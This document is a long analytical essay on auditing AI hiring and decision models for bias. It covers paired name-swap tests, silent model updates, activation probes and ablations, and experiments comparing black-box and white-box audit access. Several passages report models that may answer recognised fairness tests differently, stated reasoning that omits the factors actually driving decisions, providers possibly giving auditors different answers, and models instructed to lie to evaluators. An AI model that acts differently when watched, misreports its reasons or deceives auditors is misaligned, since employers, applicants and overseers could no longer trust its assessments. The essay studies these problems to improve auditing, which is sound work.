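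Four applications that are identical except for the names are an obvious fairness test. In a separate conversation, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. The models picked "a test of fairness" for 100% of the obvious tests when it was one of the choices, and described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias when answering in their own words.

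The models' answers about the disguised rankings depended heavily on the question format. In multiple choice, they labelled 70% of these rankings as fairness tests, but also 74% of similar rankings with no comparison between groups. When they answered in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised tests. The list of choices had probably suggested the answer. All these figures measure a model's answers about a request, which may differ from what it recognised while ranking.

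Results may depend on whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. When the models Lukk tested divided $10,000 among claimants whose requests differed only in the names, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the stories differed too, the typical model split it equally in only 2% of the race comparisons, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Part of that rise could be noise, because differing stories make each gap harder to estimate and Lukk averaged the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction.

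Lukk suggests that the models recognised the obvious tests and gave socially acceptable answers, but accepts that equal shares may be right for identical needs. Vohra and Ravikiran's results make the second explanation more plausible, because the models they tested rated all otherwise identical profiles as tied, even when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. But the models also described those comparisons as fairness tests just as often, so the experiment cannot show whether they were responding to a recognised test or sensibly treating otherwise identical applications alike.

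An employer can make its tests much less obvious by sending one version at a time, in the usual format, among genuine applications. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study never said that an application sent on its own was a fairness test. A model could still rely on a cue the employer has overlooked, as Santos-Grueiro's experiment with a small model illustrates. The employer can look for signs of this by running an obvious and a disguised version of the same test. If the gap appears only in the disguised version, the employer should trust that result more.

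### Changes to the model and its software

An audit result may also go out of date without notice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew the update within four days. The model's name did not change. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) use this case in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* to argue that a model's name does not reliably identify the system an auditor tested.

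One study examined OpenAI's "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify the configuration behind a response, which OpenAI has since deprecated. The study covered 69,600 responses to one fixed prompt, collected from six model names over two months. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of a name's responses. Four of the names were dated snapshots, which should not change.

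A new fingerprint may reflect a change of hardware and not a change in the model's behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured behaviour more directly in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular host, every hour for more than four months, and compared the log-probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of those 19 was a GPT-4o snapshot that later returned 129 different fingerprints to Ristea and Mavroudis. The two studies cover different months, but they suggest that the fingerprint changes far more often than the model's behaviour does. However, the hourly checks flagged only large shifts, so they could have missed smaller ones.

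Using log-probabilities to monitor a model for changes costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints that researchers could reach through the OpenRouter service returned them. GPT-6 Astra does not return them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case where a user has only black-box access and may want to detect further training, a new system prompt or a compressed copy of the model.

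An employer can instead rerun part of its own audit every month. If it scores the same 200 pairs each time, and repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of a change in the gap is about 0.07. This would cost about $80 a month and would probably detect a change of 0.2 points, but not one of 0.05.

The software around the model can change too. *Caught in the Cascade*, by Neumann and Singh, points out that system prompts, memory, knowledge bases and safety filters can alter a request or its answer. The employer controls some of these and the provider controls others, so perhaps neither sees their combined effect. The paper argues that audits of the model alone and of the finished application both miss what happens in between. This seems too pessimistic about measuring the result. If the employer sends its paired transcripts through the whole process, from transcription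 to the decision on a second interview, the test will include the effects of every layer, though it won't identify which layer caused a gap.

### Different answers for auditors

A provider could answer a known auditor differently from its ordinary customers. Ristea and Mavroudis note that black-box tests cannot prove which system is answering if the provider knows the tests and has prepared for them. They raise this as a possibility and do not accuse any provider of it. Chauvin and colleagues observe that being caught evading this kind of monitoring would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

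An employer that tests through its everyday account faces less of this risk than an outside auditor whom the provider can identify. The outside auditor could ask a customer to run some of the same tests, then compare the results. A clear difference would need explaining, but matching results would not prove that both had tested the same system.

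## What can be learned from a model's activations

A paired test can show that deleting an applicant's hedges raises her score, but it can't show why. The easiest way to look for the reason is to ask the model, or to read what it writes before it answers, but models often leave out things that demonstrably changed their answers.

### Stated reasons

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks gave Claude 4 Sonnet the same résumé under two names. The model recommended interviewing Tamika Williams, whose skills from government work it considered transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, citing an "outdated resume format" and a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Overall, it recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks checked the model's reasoning for the 63 résumés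 on which the name changed the decision, and none of it mentioned race or gender. Some of these changes may have been ordinary variation between runs, but that would not consistently favour one group.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for unstated influences on a model's decisions. A language model reads a few applications, suggests features that might affect the decision, and writes versions of each application with and without each feature. A feature counts as an unstated influence if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the audited model cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The researchers tested seven models. Formal writing raised loan approvals by 3.3 points for Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 points for Gemma 3 27B, and signs of good English raised them by 2.1 to 4.8 points for three models.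 When the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise a feature without saying so, the method detected the bias in 85% of cases.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But when Grok assessed loans, it noted demographics and called them irrelevant, though they may still have affected its assessments. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that asking for reasons did not reliably reduce hiring bias in 18 models and may have increased it in some.

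Auditors therefore still need to test a model's decisions, even when they can read its full reasoning. Paired tests, which need no internal access, revealed all these omissions. However, Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how a feature affects a decision would take more than black-box analysis.

### A white-box audit of the hedging penalty

Suppose a provider lets an auditor run the employer's scoring prompt and read the activations. The auditor has 500 pairs of interview answers, each with a hedged version and a plain one, and a paired test has already shown that the hedged versions score 0.60 points lower.

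The auditor first records the activations at one layer for every answer. Each answer gives a list of numbers h, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The direction that separates hedged from plain answers is the difference between their averages, scaled to length one:

d = average of h(hedged) − average of h(plain),  u = d / ‖d‖.

The projection h·u measures how far an answer lies along that direction. To make a probe, the auditor chooses a cut-off on this scale and checks how well it sorts new answers. The probe would probably sort them almost perfectly, but so would a program that searches for "I think" and "perhaps". Garg's comparison of user-attribute probes with word counts exposed the same weakness. A better test would use answers with identical hedges, some from speakers who turned out to be unsure and some from speakers who always talk that way. If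 the probe separates the two groups and a word count doesn't, the model encodes more than the presence of certain words.

Next, the auditor removes the direction:

h′ = h − (h·u)u.

Every answer now has a projection of zero. The auditor has to repeat this at each token and in each layer, since the model could otherwise work out the hedging again from the words. Zero may also be an unnatural value. If hedged answers average 6 on this scale and plain ones average 4, the model has never had to work with a 0. The auditor can instead move every answer to the midpoint, b = 5:

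h′ = h − (h·u − b)u.

Suppose removing the hedging direction reduces the score gap from 0.60 to 0.15, while removing random directions leaves it near 0.60. Then about three quarters of the penalty depends on the hedging direction. This is unsurprising, because the paired test already showed that the model reacts to hedges.

The auditor learns more by removing other directions from the activations. The auditor can build a gender direction from transcripts that differ only in names and pronouns. If removing it leaves the hedging gap at 0.58, inferred gender probably explains little of the penalty. To build a competence direction, the auditor can follow *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) and subtract the average activations for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from those for sentences claiming years of study. If hedged answers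 lie lower along this direction and removing it shrinks the gap to 0.20, the model is apparently treating hedges as a sign of weaker ability.

### Bias in realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks made this kind of edit to models with a measurable bias. They took 111 résumés of IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results average over the four.

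With a bare prompt, the models looked fair, and the gap between Black and white candidates in the four open models was about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company name, job locations and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. When the researchers asked the closed models to write out their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap was 12 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, even after the researchers deleted all language about diversity from Meta's text.

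They found the race and gender directions for the edit using a separate set of short, machine-written scenarios. They scaled each component of the direction by how much it normally varies, then moved every activation to the midpoint, at every token and layer. The gaps in the four open models fell below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 points in every case.

A further test makes it more likely that the edit acted on inferred race. The researchers replaced the names on the résumés with membership of an alumni group, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Directions built from names also reduced this gap, and because names carry no information about where someone studied, the gap is less likely to have been a reaction to the colleges' prestige or specialisms.

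The edit had side effects, which varied between models. MMLU is a general test of knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | MMLU score before and after | Interview rate with realistic prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% / 79.8% | 39.7% / 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% / 75.2% | 79.6% / 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% / 76.2% | 83.1% / 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% / 69.5% | 53.5% / 67.0% |

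Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the change for Gemma-3 12B. Its average rate rose by 13.5 points. Even if its race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would have lifted the average by only 12 points. Setting the directions to zero instead of the midpoint damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

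The auditor of a closed model could have found this bias without any of these edits, because it appeared in the interview decisions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as soon as the prompts became realistic. Karvonen and Marks also tried to use activations on simple prompts to predict whether a model would later show bias. Features related to race and gender seemed to matter more in the models that later showed larger gaps. But they drew no firm conclusion, because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they got inconsistent results when they tried to predict which anti-discrimination instructions would fail.

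Newer models may not have this bias in the same form. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) changed the demographic cues in CVs and found no statistically significant effect on the scores or rankings given by GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The changes altered Luna's shortlist about as much as rerunning the same CVs did, and altered Sol's less than rerunning did. According to the paper, this does not imply an absence of bias, because random variation can hide it. But without a measurable gap in the scores for an ablation to close, an auditor would have to look for differences in the activations themselves.

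### Differences that do not reach the output

Fuentes and Mueller looked for such differences in three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models professional questions, added a sentence about the user, and measured how far the activations lay along their competence direction. Adults scored higher than children, as one would hope, but in Gemma-2 2B, white and Black users also scored higher than Hispanic and Asian users. Race and gender had much less effect on the complexity of the models' answers, which the researchers used to measure how expert a reader the answers were written for.

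They then examined hiring decisions and found no significant differences between groups. The competence direction could still change decisions, however. Gemma-2 2B normally accepted 49.6% of candidates. It accepted 74.6% when the researchers added the direction to its activations, a technique called *steering*, and 24.8% when they subtracted it.

This is the most direct support for the view that activations contain evidence of bias that outputs lack, but it is weaker than it first appears. According to the caption of the paper's main chart, there were no significant differences by gender or race, although this may refer only to the complexity of the answers. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often scored higher on competence than accepted ones. Steering can also change activations much more than a user's race would, so it shows that the direction could affect a decision, but not that the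 differences between groups did.

The differences between groups in the activations would matter if another prompt made them affect the outputs. This is plausible because bias appeared suddenly when Karvonen and Marks made their prompts realistic. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that hostile prompts or further training might have this effect, but they did not test it. An auditor who finds a gap in the activations therefore has reason to run more tests on the outputs.

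Evidence from a model's activations can also agree with what the model does. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* reports that alignment, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower hiring odds and the representations of gender and race towards higher odds. The models' decisions showed the same pattern.

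### Replacing an applicant's race inside the model

A single direction may not capture everything a model encodes about race. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), Nguyen and Tan searched for a subspace, a set of several hundred directions. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, invented profiles of university and job applicants whose names suggested their race. In the admissions task, Gemma accepted 62% of applicants with white names and about 50% of those with Black names.

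The search works by swapping. For a target applicant t and a source applicant s, the edit is

h′(t) = (I − P)h(t) + P h(s),

where P picks out the part of an activation that lies in the subspace and I − P picks out the rest. The edited activation keeps the target's grades and takes its race from the source. A computer adjusts P until the edited model decides as it would have if the target had had the source's name. For Gemma, the best subspace matched that decision 85% of the time in admissions and 84% in hiring.

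Nguyen and Tan then tried to remove the bias by averaging the subspace across races or deleting it. Their bias score takes the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions for the same profile across four racial groups, averages it over profiles and multiplies by 100. It runs from 0 to 50. These are Gemma's results:

| Edit | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: change in acceptance rate | Hiring: bias score | Hiring: change in acceptance rate |
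|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | – | 8.55 | – |
| Average the race subspace | 5.75 | +5.0 points | 5.31 | +2.3 points |
| Delete the race subspace | 2.60 | +7.6 points | 0.00 | −64.4 points |
| Delete a random subspace | 0.00 | −55.4 points | 0.00 | −64.4 points |

The three models with perfect bias scores rejected everyone. An audit report that gave only the bias score would rank them best. Deleting the subspace removed 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, or about a quarter, probably including much that had nothing to do with race.

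The subspace for admissions also worked on hiring, where averaging it reduced the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67. But when the researchers presented the admissions profile as a bulleted list, the same edit cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and a different method, and their directions carried over much better from one kind of prompt to another. It isn't clear which of the two differences was responsible. Until it is, an employer would want a provider to run such tests on the employer's own prompt.

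### Readable features and patient race

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to split activations into parts that people can read. It is a second network that rebuilds each activation from a large dictionary of features:

h ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … ,

where each w is a direction and each z is the strength of the corresponding feature. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero for any one token, in the hope that the few remaining features each stand for something recognisable.

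In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used dictionaries of about 16,000 features for two small Gemma models. They ran hospital discharge notes through the models and looked for the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. This feature responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

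The researchers then strengthened this feature while the models judged whether 500 patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening the equivalent features for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason. However, this feature also responds to gunshot wounds, so strengthening it may have raised the predicted risk through its link with violence. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of race.

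In a simple task, removing the feature worked better than an instruction. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and removing the feature lowered it to 46%. In more realistic clinical tasks, instructions worked better. Removing all the race-related features had no effect in three of five comparisons and very little in the other two, while an instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the racial difference in four. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in a detailed note, race may be spread across many features and mixed with clinical information. Instructions are not dependable either. In Nguyen and Tan's hiring task, telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score from 8.55 to 20.34.

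Feature labels can also mislead. One feature had the published label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" but responded to heart valve replacements. An auditor who searched the labels for "hesitation" or "gender" could miss the features that matter in an interview, or pick the wrong ones.

### Removing bias without removing recognition

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* tested whether an edit to Gemma-2 9B can remove stereotypes while leaving its recognition of race and gender intact. The model had to match names to races and genders, which requires recognition, and then match occupations to races and genders, which invites stereotypes. The researchers measured bias as how far the model's answers about occupations were from an even split.

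The researchers removed the features that most influenced how the model matched names. Racial bias about occupations fell by 34.2%, while accuracy in recognising the race associated with names fell by only 2.1%. Gender bias fell by 6.1%, and accuracy rose slightly. Recognition and stereotyping therefore seem to rely on partly separate features. But the result depended heavily on how they chose the features, and one alternative method increased racial bias by more than 95%. In a third task, which asked what level of education each occupation requires, the method that had worked for race increased bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" almost regardless of the job.

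The edit that reduced racial bias overall increased it for some occupations. It brought the answers for engineers and developers closer to an even split but moved those for janitors and carpenters further from it, so an employer hiring carpenters would have had a more biased model than before.

The most influential features responded mainly to formal, technical and academic language, not to words about race or gender. If a hiring model associates a way of speaking with a group, hesitant speech might be part of that association, but the study did not include hedges.

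### Reasons to distrust internal evidence

A feature can be easy to read from a model's activations and still be a poor guide to the model's decisions. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) built a gender direction from nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he" and placed 470 first names along it in four open models. The names' positions matched their real gender balance fairly well and shifted with context. For example, describing Jody as a nurse moved the name toward the feminine end. But when the models guessed people's occupations from biographies, the names' positions were only weakly related to the bias in the guesses. An and colleagues conclude that it remains hard to detect bias reliably this way. In one set of results, the model's answers when asked whether a name was male or female correlated more strongly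 with the real gender balance (0.87) than its activations did (0.65).

This counts against reading a bias directly off the activations, but less against removing a direction from them and measuring how the decisions change, because that test does not depend on a name's position predicting anything.

An auditor who finds little sign of a group in a model's activations cannot conclude that the model is fair either. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), Sun, Mao and colleagues asked Llama 3 models to pair the words "black" and "white" with terms for guilt, weapons and negative qualities. Alignment made the 70-billion-parameter model much less likely to agree with openly racist statements, but it raised the share of pairings that linked "black" with the negative term from 64.1% to 91.4%. In a smaller aligned model, the activations for "black" seemed to represent a colour more than a race. Inserting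 activations from a phrase explicitly about race reduced that model's negative pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%.

The words are ambiguous, so some of this may be an association with the colour rather than with people. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model linked the Black names with the negative term 38.5% of the time, less than the 50% expected of an unbiased model. Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that a model that encodes race less is less biased.

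Interpretation can also mislead the people who rely on it. Huang and Hooker describe insurance models that come with *partial dependence plots*, charts that show how the predicted risk changes with a feature such as the driver's age. To draw one, an analyst gives every customer in the data the same age, averages the predictions, and repeats this for each age. Some of the resulting customers are unrealistic, such as young drivers with decades of experience. A company can change how its model treats these unrealistic customers, which flattens the chart but barely changes the predictions for real ones, so a board that relies on the chart could approve the model without checking which customers it overcharges.

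Huang and Hooker studied charts of inputs and outputs, not activations, but a provider that chooses the texts, layers and directions for an internal audit could also present a reassuring result, intentionally or not. To guard against this, the provider could let the auditor choose them, include random directions for comparison and run the edits on real transcripts. Huang and Hooker recommend examining the model's decisions about real groups of customers, which the employer can already do for its applicants.

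### How far the third premise holds

On the evidence so far, a model's activations and weights rarely settle whether its processing is fair, although the argument that customers cannot audit closed models depends on the assumption that they do. Activations and weights can provide good evidence about the cause of a gap already found in the outputs, especially when the suspected cause is definite, like inferred race, and the auditor can obtain many examples of it. Karvonen and Marks's test with the colleges is the best case of this.

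A successful edit is also more informative than a failed one. If removing a gender direction closes a gap in scores and removing random directions does not, the model was very probably using gender or something closely tied to it. If the gap remains, the model may not be using gender, the auditor may have found the wrong direction, or another pathway may have taken over. An internal audit is therefore better at supporting an applicant's suspicion that the model gave her a lower score because she is a woman than at ruling it out.

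These experiments edited only open models with at most 27 billion parameters, most of which answered in a word or two. A reasoning model is harder to test because an edit changes the reasoning it writes before answering as well as the score. The auditor would have to run each version many times and compare averages, much as an outside tester does now.

None of the studies looked for a bias against one individual. In principle, an auditor could run an employee's tasks once with her own history and once with a colleague's, subtract the second run's average activations from the first's, and remove the resulting direction from the model's activations. But that direction would include every difference between the two histories, from job titles to writing style. If the bias comes from a stored note, deleting the note would be a cleaner test.

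## How much access each question needs

Deeper access helps with some questions far more than with others. An employer that wants to know whether its interview model scores women lower than men may learn more from another thousand transcripts than from the model's activations. The activations may be more useful to an applicant who wants to know why the model gave her a 3. Researchers have debated for several years how much access auditors need, and in November 2026 two groups published experiments that measured this for particular tasks.

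### The case against black-box audits

When Casper, Ezell and colleagues wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), every publicly known outside audit of a leading closed model had been black-box. Some in the industry wanted audits to stay that way. While lobbying over the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They compare a black-box audit to evaluating software without reading or changing its code.

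Their main objection is that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. A wrong guess can make a faulty model look safe. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An outside auditor also can't test the model separately from the filters that screen its inputs and outputs.

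With white-box access, the auditor can search for faults more directly, for example by using the *gradient*, which shows how much the output would change if each number in the model's internal version of the text changed slightly. In an interview transcript, the gradient could point to the words that do most to lower the score, including words nobody had thought to test. This works less well for text than for images, because an auditor can make a pixel slightly darker but can't change a word by a small amount. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and add that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

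They also ask for outside-the-box information, partly because it helps an auditor decide where to look. For instance, an auditor who knew that a provider had trained its model on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people would have a better idea of which social biases to test for.

Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. In their most ambitious claim, Casper and colleagues suggest that looking inside the model can supply some of the evidence needed to rule faults out. Their example is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. A black-box auditor can only look for pandering in the model's answers to conservative and liberal users. A white-box auditor could train a probe to tell from the model's activations which side the user is on. If no probe could do so, the model would have nothing to base its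 pandering on.

This reasoning would seldom clear a model of unfairness. In the example, the user has stated a political view, and a capable model will almost certainly encode it. It will also encode that an applicant said "I think", and usually the applicant's gender, because choosing pronouns depends on it. The argument works only for something the model has no reason to encode. Casper and colleagues describe a second route to assurance, understanding a model's computations well enough to predict its behaviour on whole classes of input. They accept that nobody has worked out how to do this at scale, which is still true for the models employers buy.

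"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concludes that a rigorous audit needs white-box and thorough outside-the-box access, though these alone are not sufficient. Its evidence comes from many separate studies, a large share of them about attacks and harmful capabilities. This evidence shows that extra access gives an auditor more methods, but it can't show how much better the auditor would do on a particular question.

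### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured this by comparing levels of access on the same task, while also varying the number of queries and the auditor's computing power. Their auditor is a neural network that takes in whatever the level of access allows, such as the audited model's answers or activations, and outputs a verdict. The researchers train it on cases where they know the right verdict and score it on new ones. They use the network's size to represent computing power because a larger network can pick up more complicated patterns.

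They trained an auditor for every combination of access, queries and size on a grid, 64 times each, with different random starts and different data. Let P(a, n, c) be the quality of an audit with access a, n queries and computing power c. Suppose they had found that

P(outputs only, 1,000 queries, c) = P(activations, 100 queries, c).

Then 900 extra queries would be as useful as the activations, and an auditor who was refused one could ask for the other. Only a researcher with full access and known answers can work out these equivalences, so auditors can use the results as a guide but can't use the method itself to audit a closed model. The scores are minimum estimates, because a better-designed auditor might get more out of the same resources.

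For the fairness task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data. Each classifier had five inputs (a person's group and four other numbers) and three small hidden layers. During training, the researchers rewarded or penalised the demographic parity gap to different degrees, so the classifiers had a wide range of gaps. The auditor saw between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, and had to estimate the gap.

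For auditors of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger auditor cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the raw score and all the hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large auditor, the classifier's yes-or-no answers alone were enough for a fairly accurate estimate.

This result is what one would expect, as Goyal and colleagues note, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An employer can see the same thing in its own figures. If 38% of men and 30% of women get a second interview and the employer tests 1,000 transcripts from each group, the standard error of the gap is

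√(0.38 × 0.62/1,000 + 0.30 × 0.70/1,000) ≈ 0.021.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from which applicants happened to be in the sample, and access to the model's activations would do little to reduce it.

The experiment therefore supports black-box audits of output properties but doesn't settle anything about internal ones. Two of the classifiers could have had the same gap, one because it used the person's group directly and the other because it used a number that differed between groups. The auditors didn't have to tell these cases apart. A classifier that reads five numbers is also a poor model of one that reads a 10,000-token transcript.

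### False answers to an auditor

In another task, the auditor had to detect a dishonest developer. The 1,500 audited models were again small classifiers with five inputs. When the auditor sent a query, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the answer. The auditor saw the query and the reported response and had to say whether the model had produced that response to that query.

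Goyal and colleagues scored these audits by AUROC, another name for the AUC used in BAFA. Here it measures the probability that the auditor gives a randomly chosen false response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Auditors given only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Adding access to the raw score raised the average across auditor sizes and query counts by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output then raised it by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. With all of this access, the average was roughly 0.69, which is far from reliable. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer nearest the input helps because it keeps information about the input that later layers have lost.

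Detection was harder when the developer cheated more carefully. In the main experiment, the developer picked a substitute on which the model was about as confident as on the real query. When the researchers dropped this requirement and used the nearest input with the opposite answer, the model tended to be unusually unsure of the substitutes, and the raw score alone was enough to identify them almost every time.

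Black-box auditors failed here partly because they had no honest answers from the particular classifier they were auditing to compare with the ones they received. A real auditor could get some from one of the provider's ordinary customers. Goyal and colleagues did not test this, but an independent source of answers might sometimes replace access to hidden layers.

### Lies in four language models

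The third experiment used real language models: Mistral Small 3.1 24B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city, and a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and answered incorrectly about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instruction.

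The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest auditor. Each column includes everything to its left.

| Transcripts for training | Reply text | Log-probabilities added | Hidden layer nearest the output added | Five more hidden layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 300 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

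Access to a single hidden layer accounted for most of the improvement. With it, an auditor trained on 100 transcripts scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for one trained on 3,000 transcripts without it. The latter also used log-probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra customers don't get, and the corresponding score for text alone was 0.86. With 3,000 transcripts, making the auditor 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at any level of access. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the auditor's size made a difference of 0.067 to 0.097, depending on the model.

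The benefit of access to a hidden layer, compared with having more transcripts, varied widely between models. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave a better audit than 100 with one (0.88 against 0.85), and for Gemma the two were level at 0.93. For Qwen, the 100 transcripts with a hidden layer gave a much better audit (0.98 against 0.88). A regulator that set an access requirement after testing Gemma would have little idea whether it was suitable for Qwen. Goyal and colleagues warn of the same problem, because the score for text alone also varied considerably between models.

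These scores are easier to judge as error rates. If suspicion scores follow bell curves with the same spread for lies and honest replies, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 5% of honest replies, an AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to catching about 63% of lies, and 0.99 to about 95%. If lies were rare, even an auditor scoring 0.99 would produce mostly false alarms. Among 10,000 replies with 100 lies, it would flag 95 lies and 495 honest replies.

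Results were much worse on kinds of lie that the auditors had not seen in training. These were cases where a model denied knowing the answer to a question with a harmful purpose, picked a wrong option when answering one, or described its character as the opposite of what it had said before. With all the layers and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Under the same assumptions as before, the auditor would catch about 15% of lies. Llama's score fell by 0.18 for false self-descriptions and by 0.49, to no better than chance, for wrong options.

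Extra resources sometimes made auditors worse at detecting new kinds of lie. For auditors with access to every layer, increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on new kinds of lie from about 0.70 to 0.67. For lies about multiple-choice options, auditors did best with text and log-probabilities and slightly worse when they also had access to hidden layers. The likely reason is that they had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. The activations came from models with the instruction to deceive in their context, so an auditor may partly have learned to detect the instruction instead of the lie.

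An auditor of hiring models could run into the same problem. The easiest way to get training examples of a biased model is to tell a model to penalise women or hesitant speakers. A detector trained on those examples might learn to recognise the instruction, and so miss a bias that a model had picked up from its training data. None of these auditors looked for bias, so this is only a plausible risk.

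The comparison also made black-box auditors judge from one transcript, a restriction that a real audit would not impose. The makers of the dataset had identified lies using only ordinary queries, by asking each model the same things under neutral conditions and checking whether its replies agreed. An auditor who could repeat the question without the hidden instruction would often not need access to hidden layers. Paired tests are useful to the employer because they also let it choose what to ask.

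### An audit by queries alone

A hospital that buys a program to predict which patients will die often sees only the predictions. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find faults in such programs by querying them. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients, and trained four kinds of model to predict each of two outcomes from 25 facts about each patient, making eight clean models. They then made 24 faulty copies, each with one planted flaw.

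There were three kinds of flaws. Some models underestimated the risk for a subgroup, for example predicting 27% when the correct prediction was 50%. Some treated an established risk factor as protective, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It had no information about which models were faulty or whether anyone had planted flaws, and Liu and Yang set the rules for judging its reports before the first run. Its only tool ran calculations and returned the audited model's predictions. A typical run took 16 minutes.

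Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the weakest of the reversed risk factors. Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

A user would still have had trouble with the rest of the list. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% failed the check. Most of those that failed described something real but small, but 15% of the 1,089 described something they could not find in the model. Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models. An employer that uses a language model to audit its interview scorer should therefore confirm each reported problem with its own paired test.

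A simple script found all 24 flaws. The comparison with Astra was uneven, because the people who wrote the script knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. But Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how well Astra would find other kinds.

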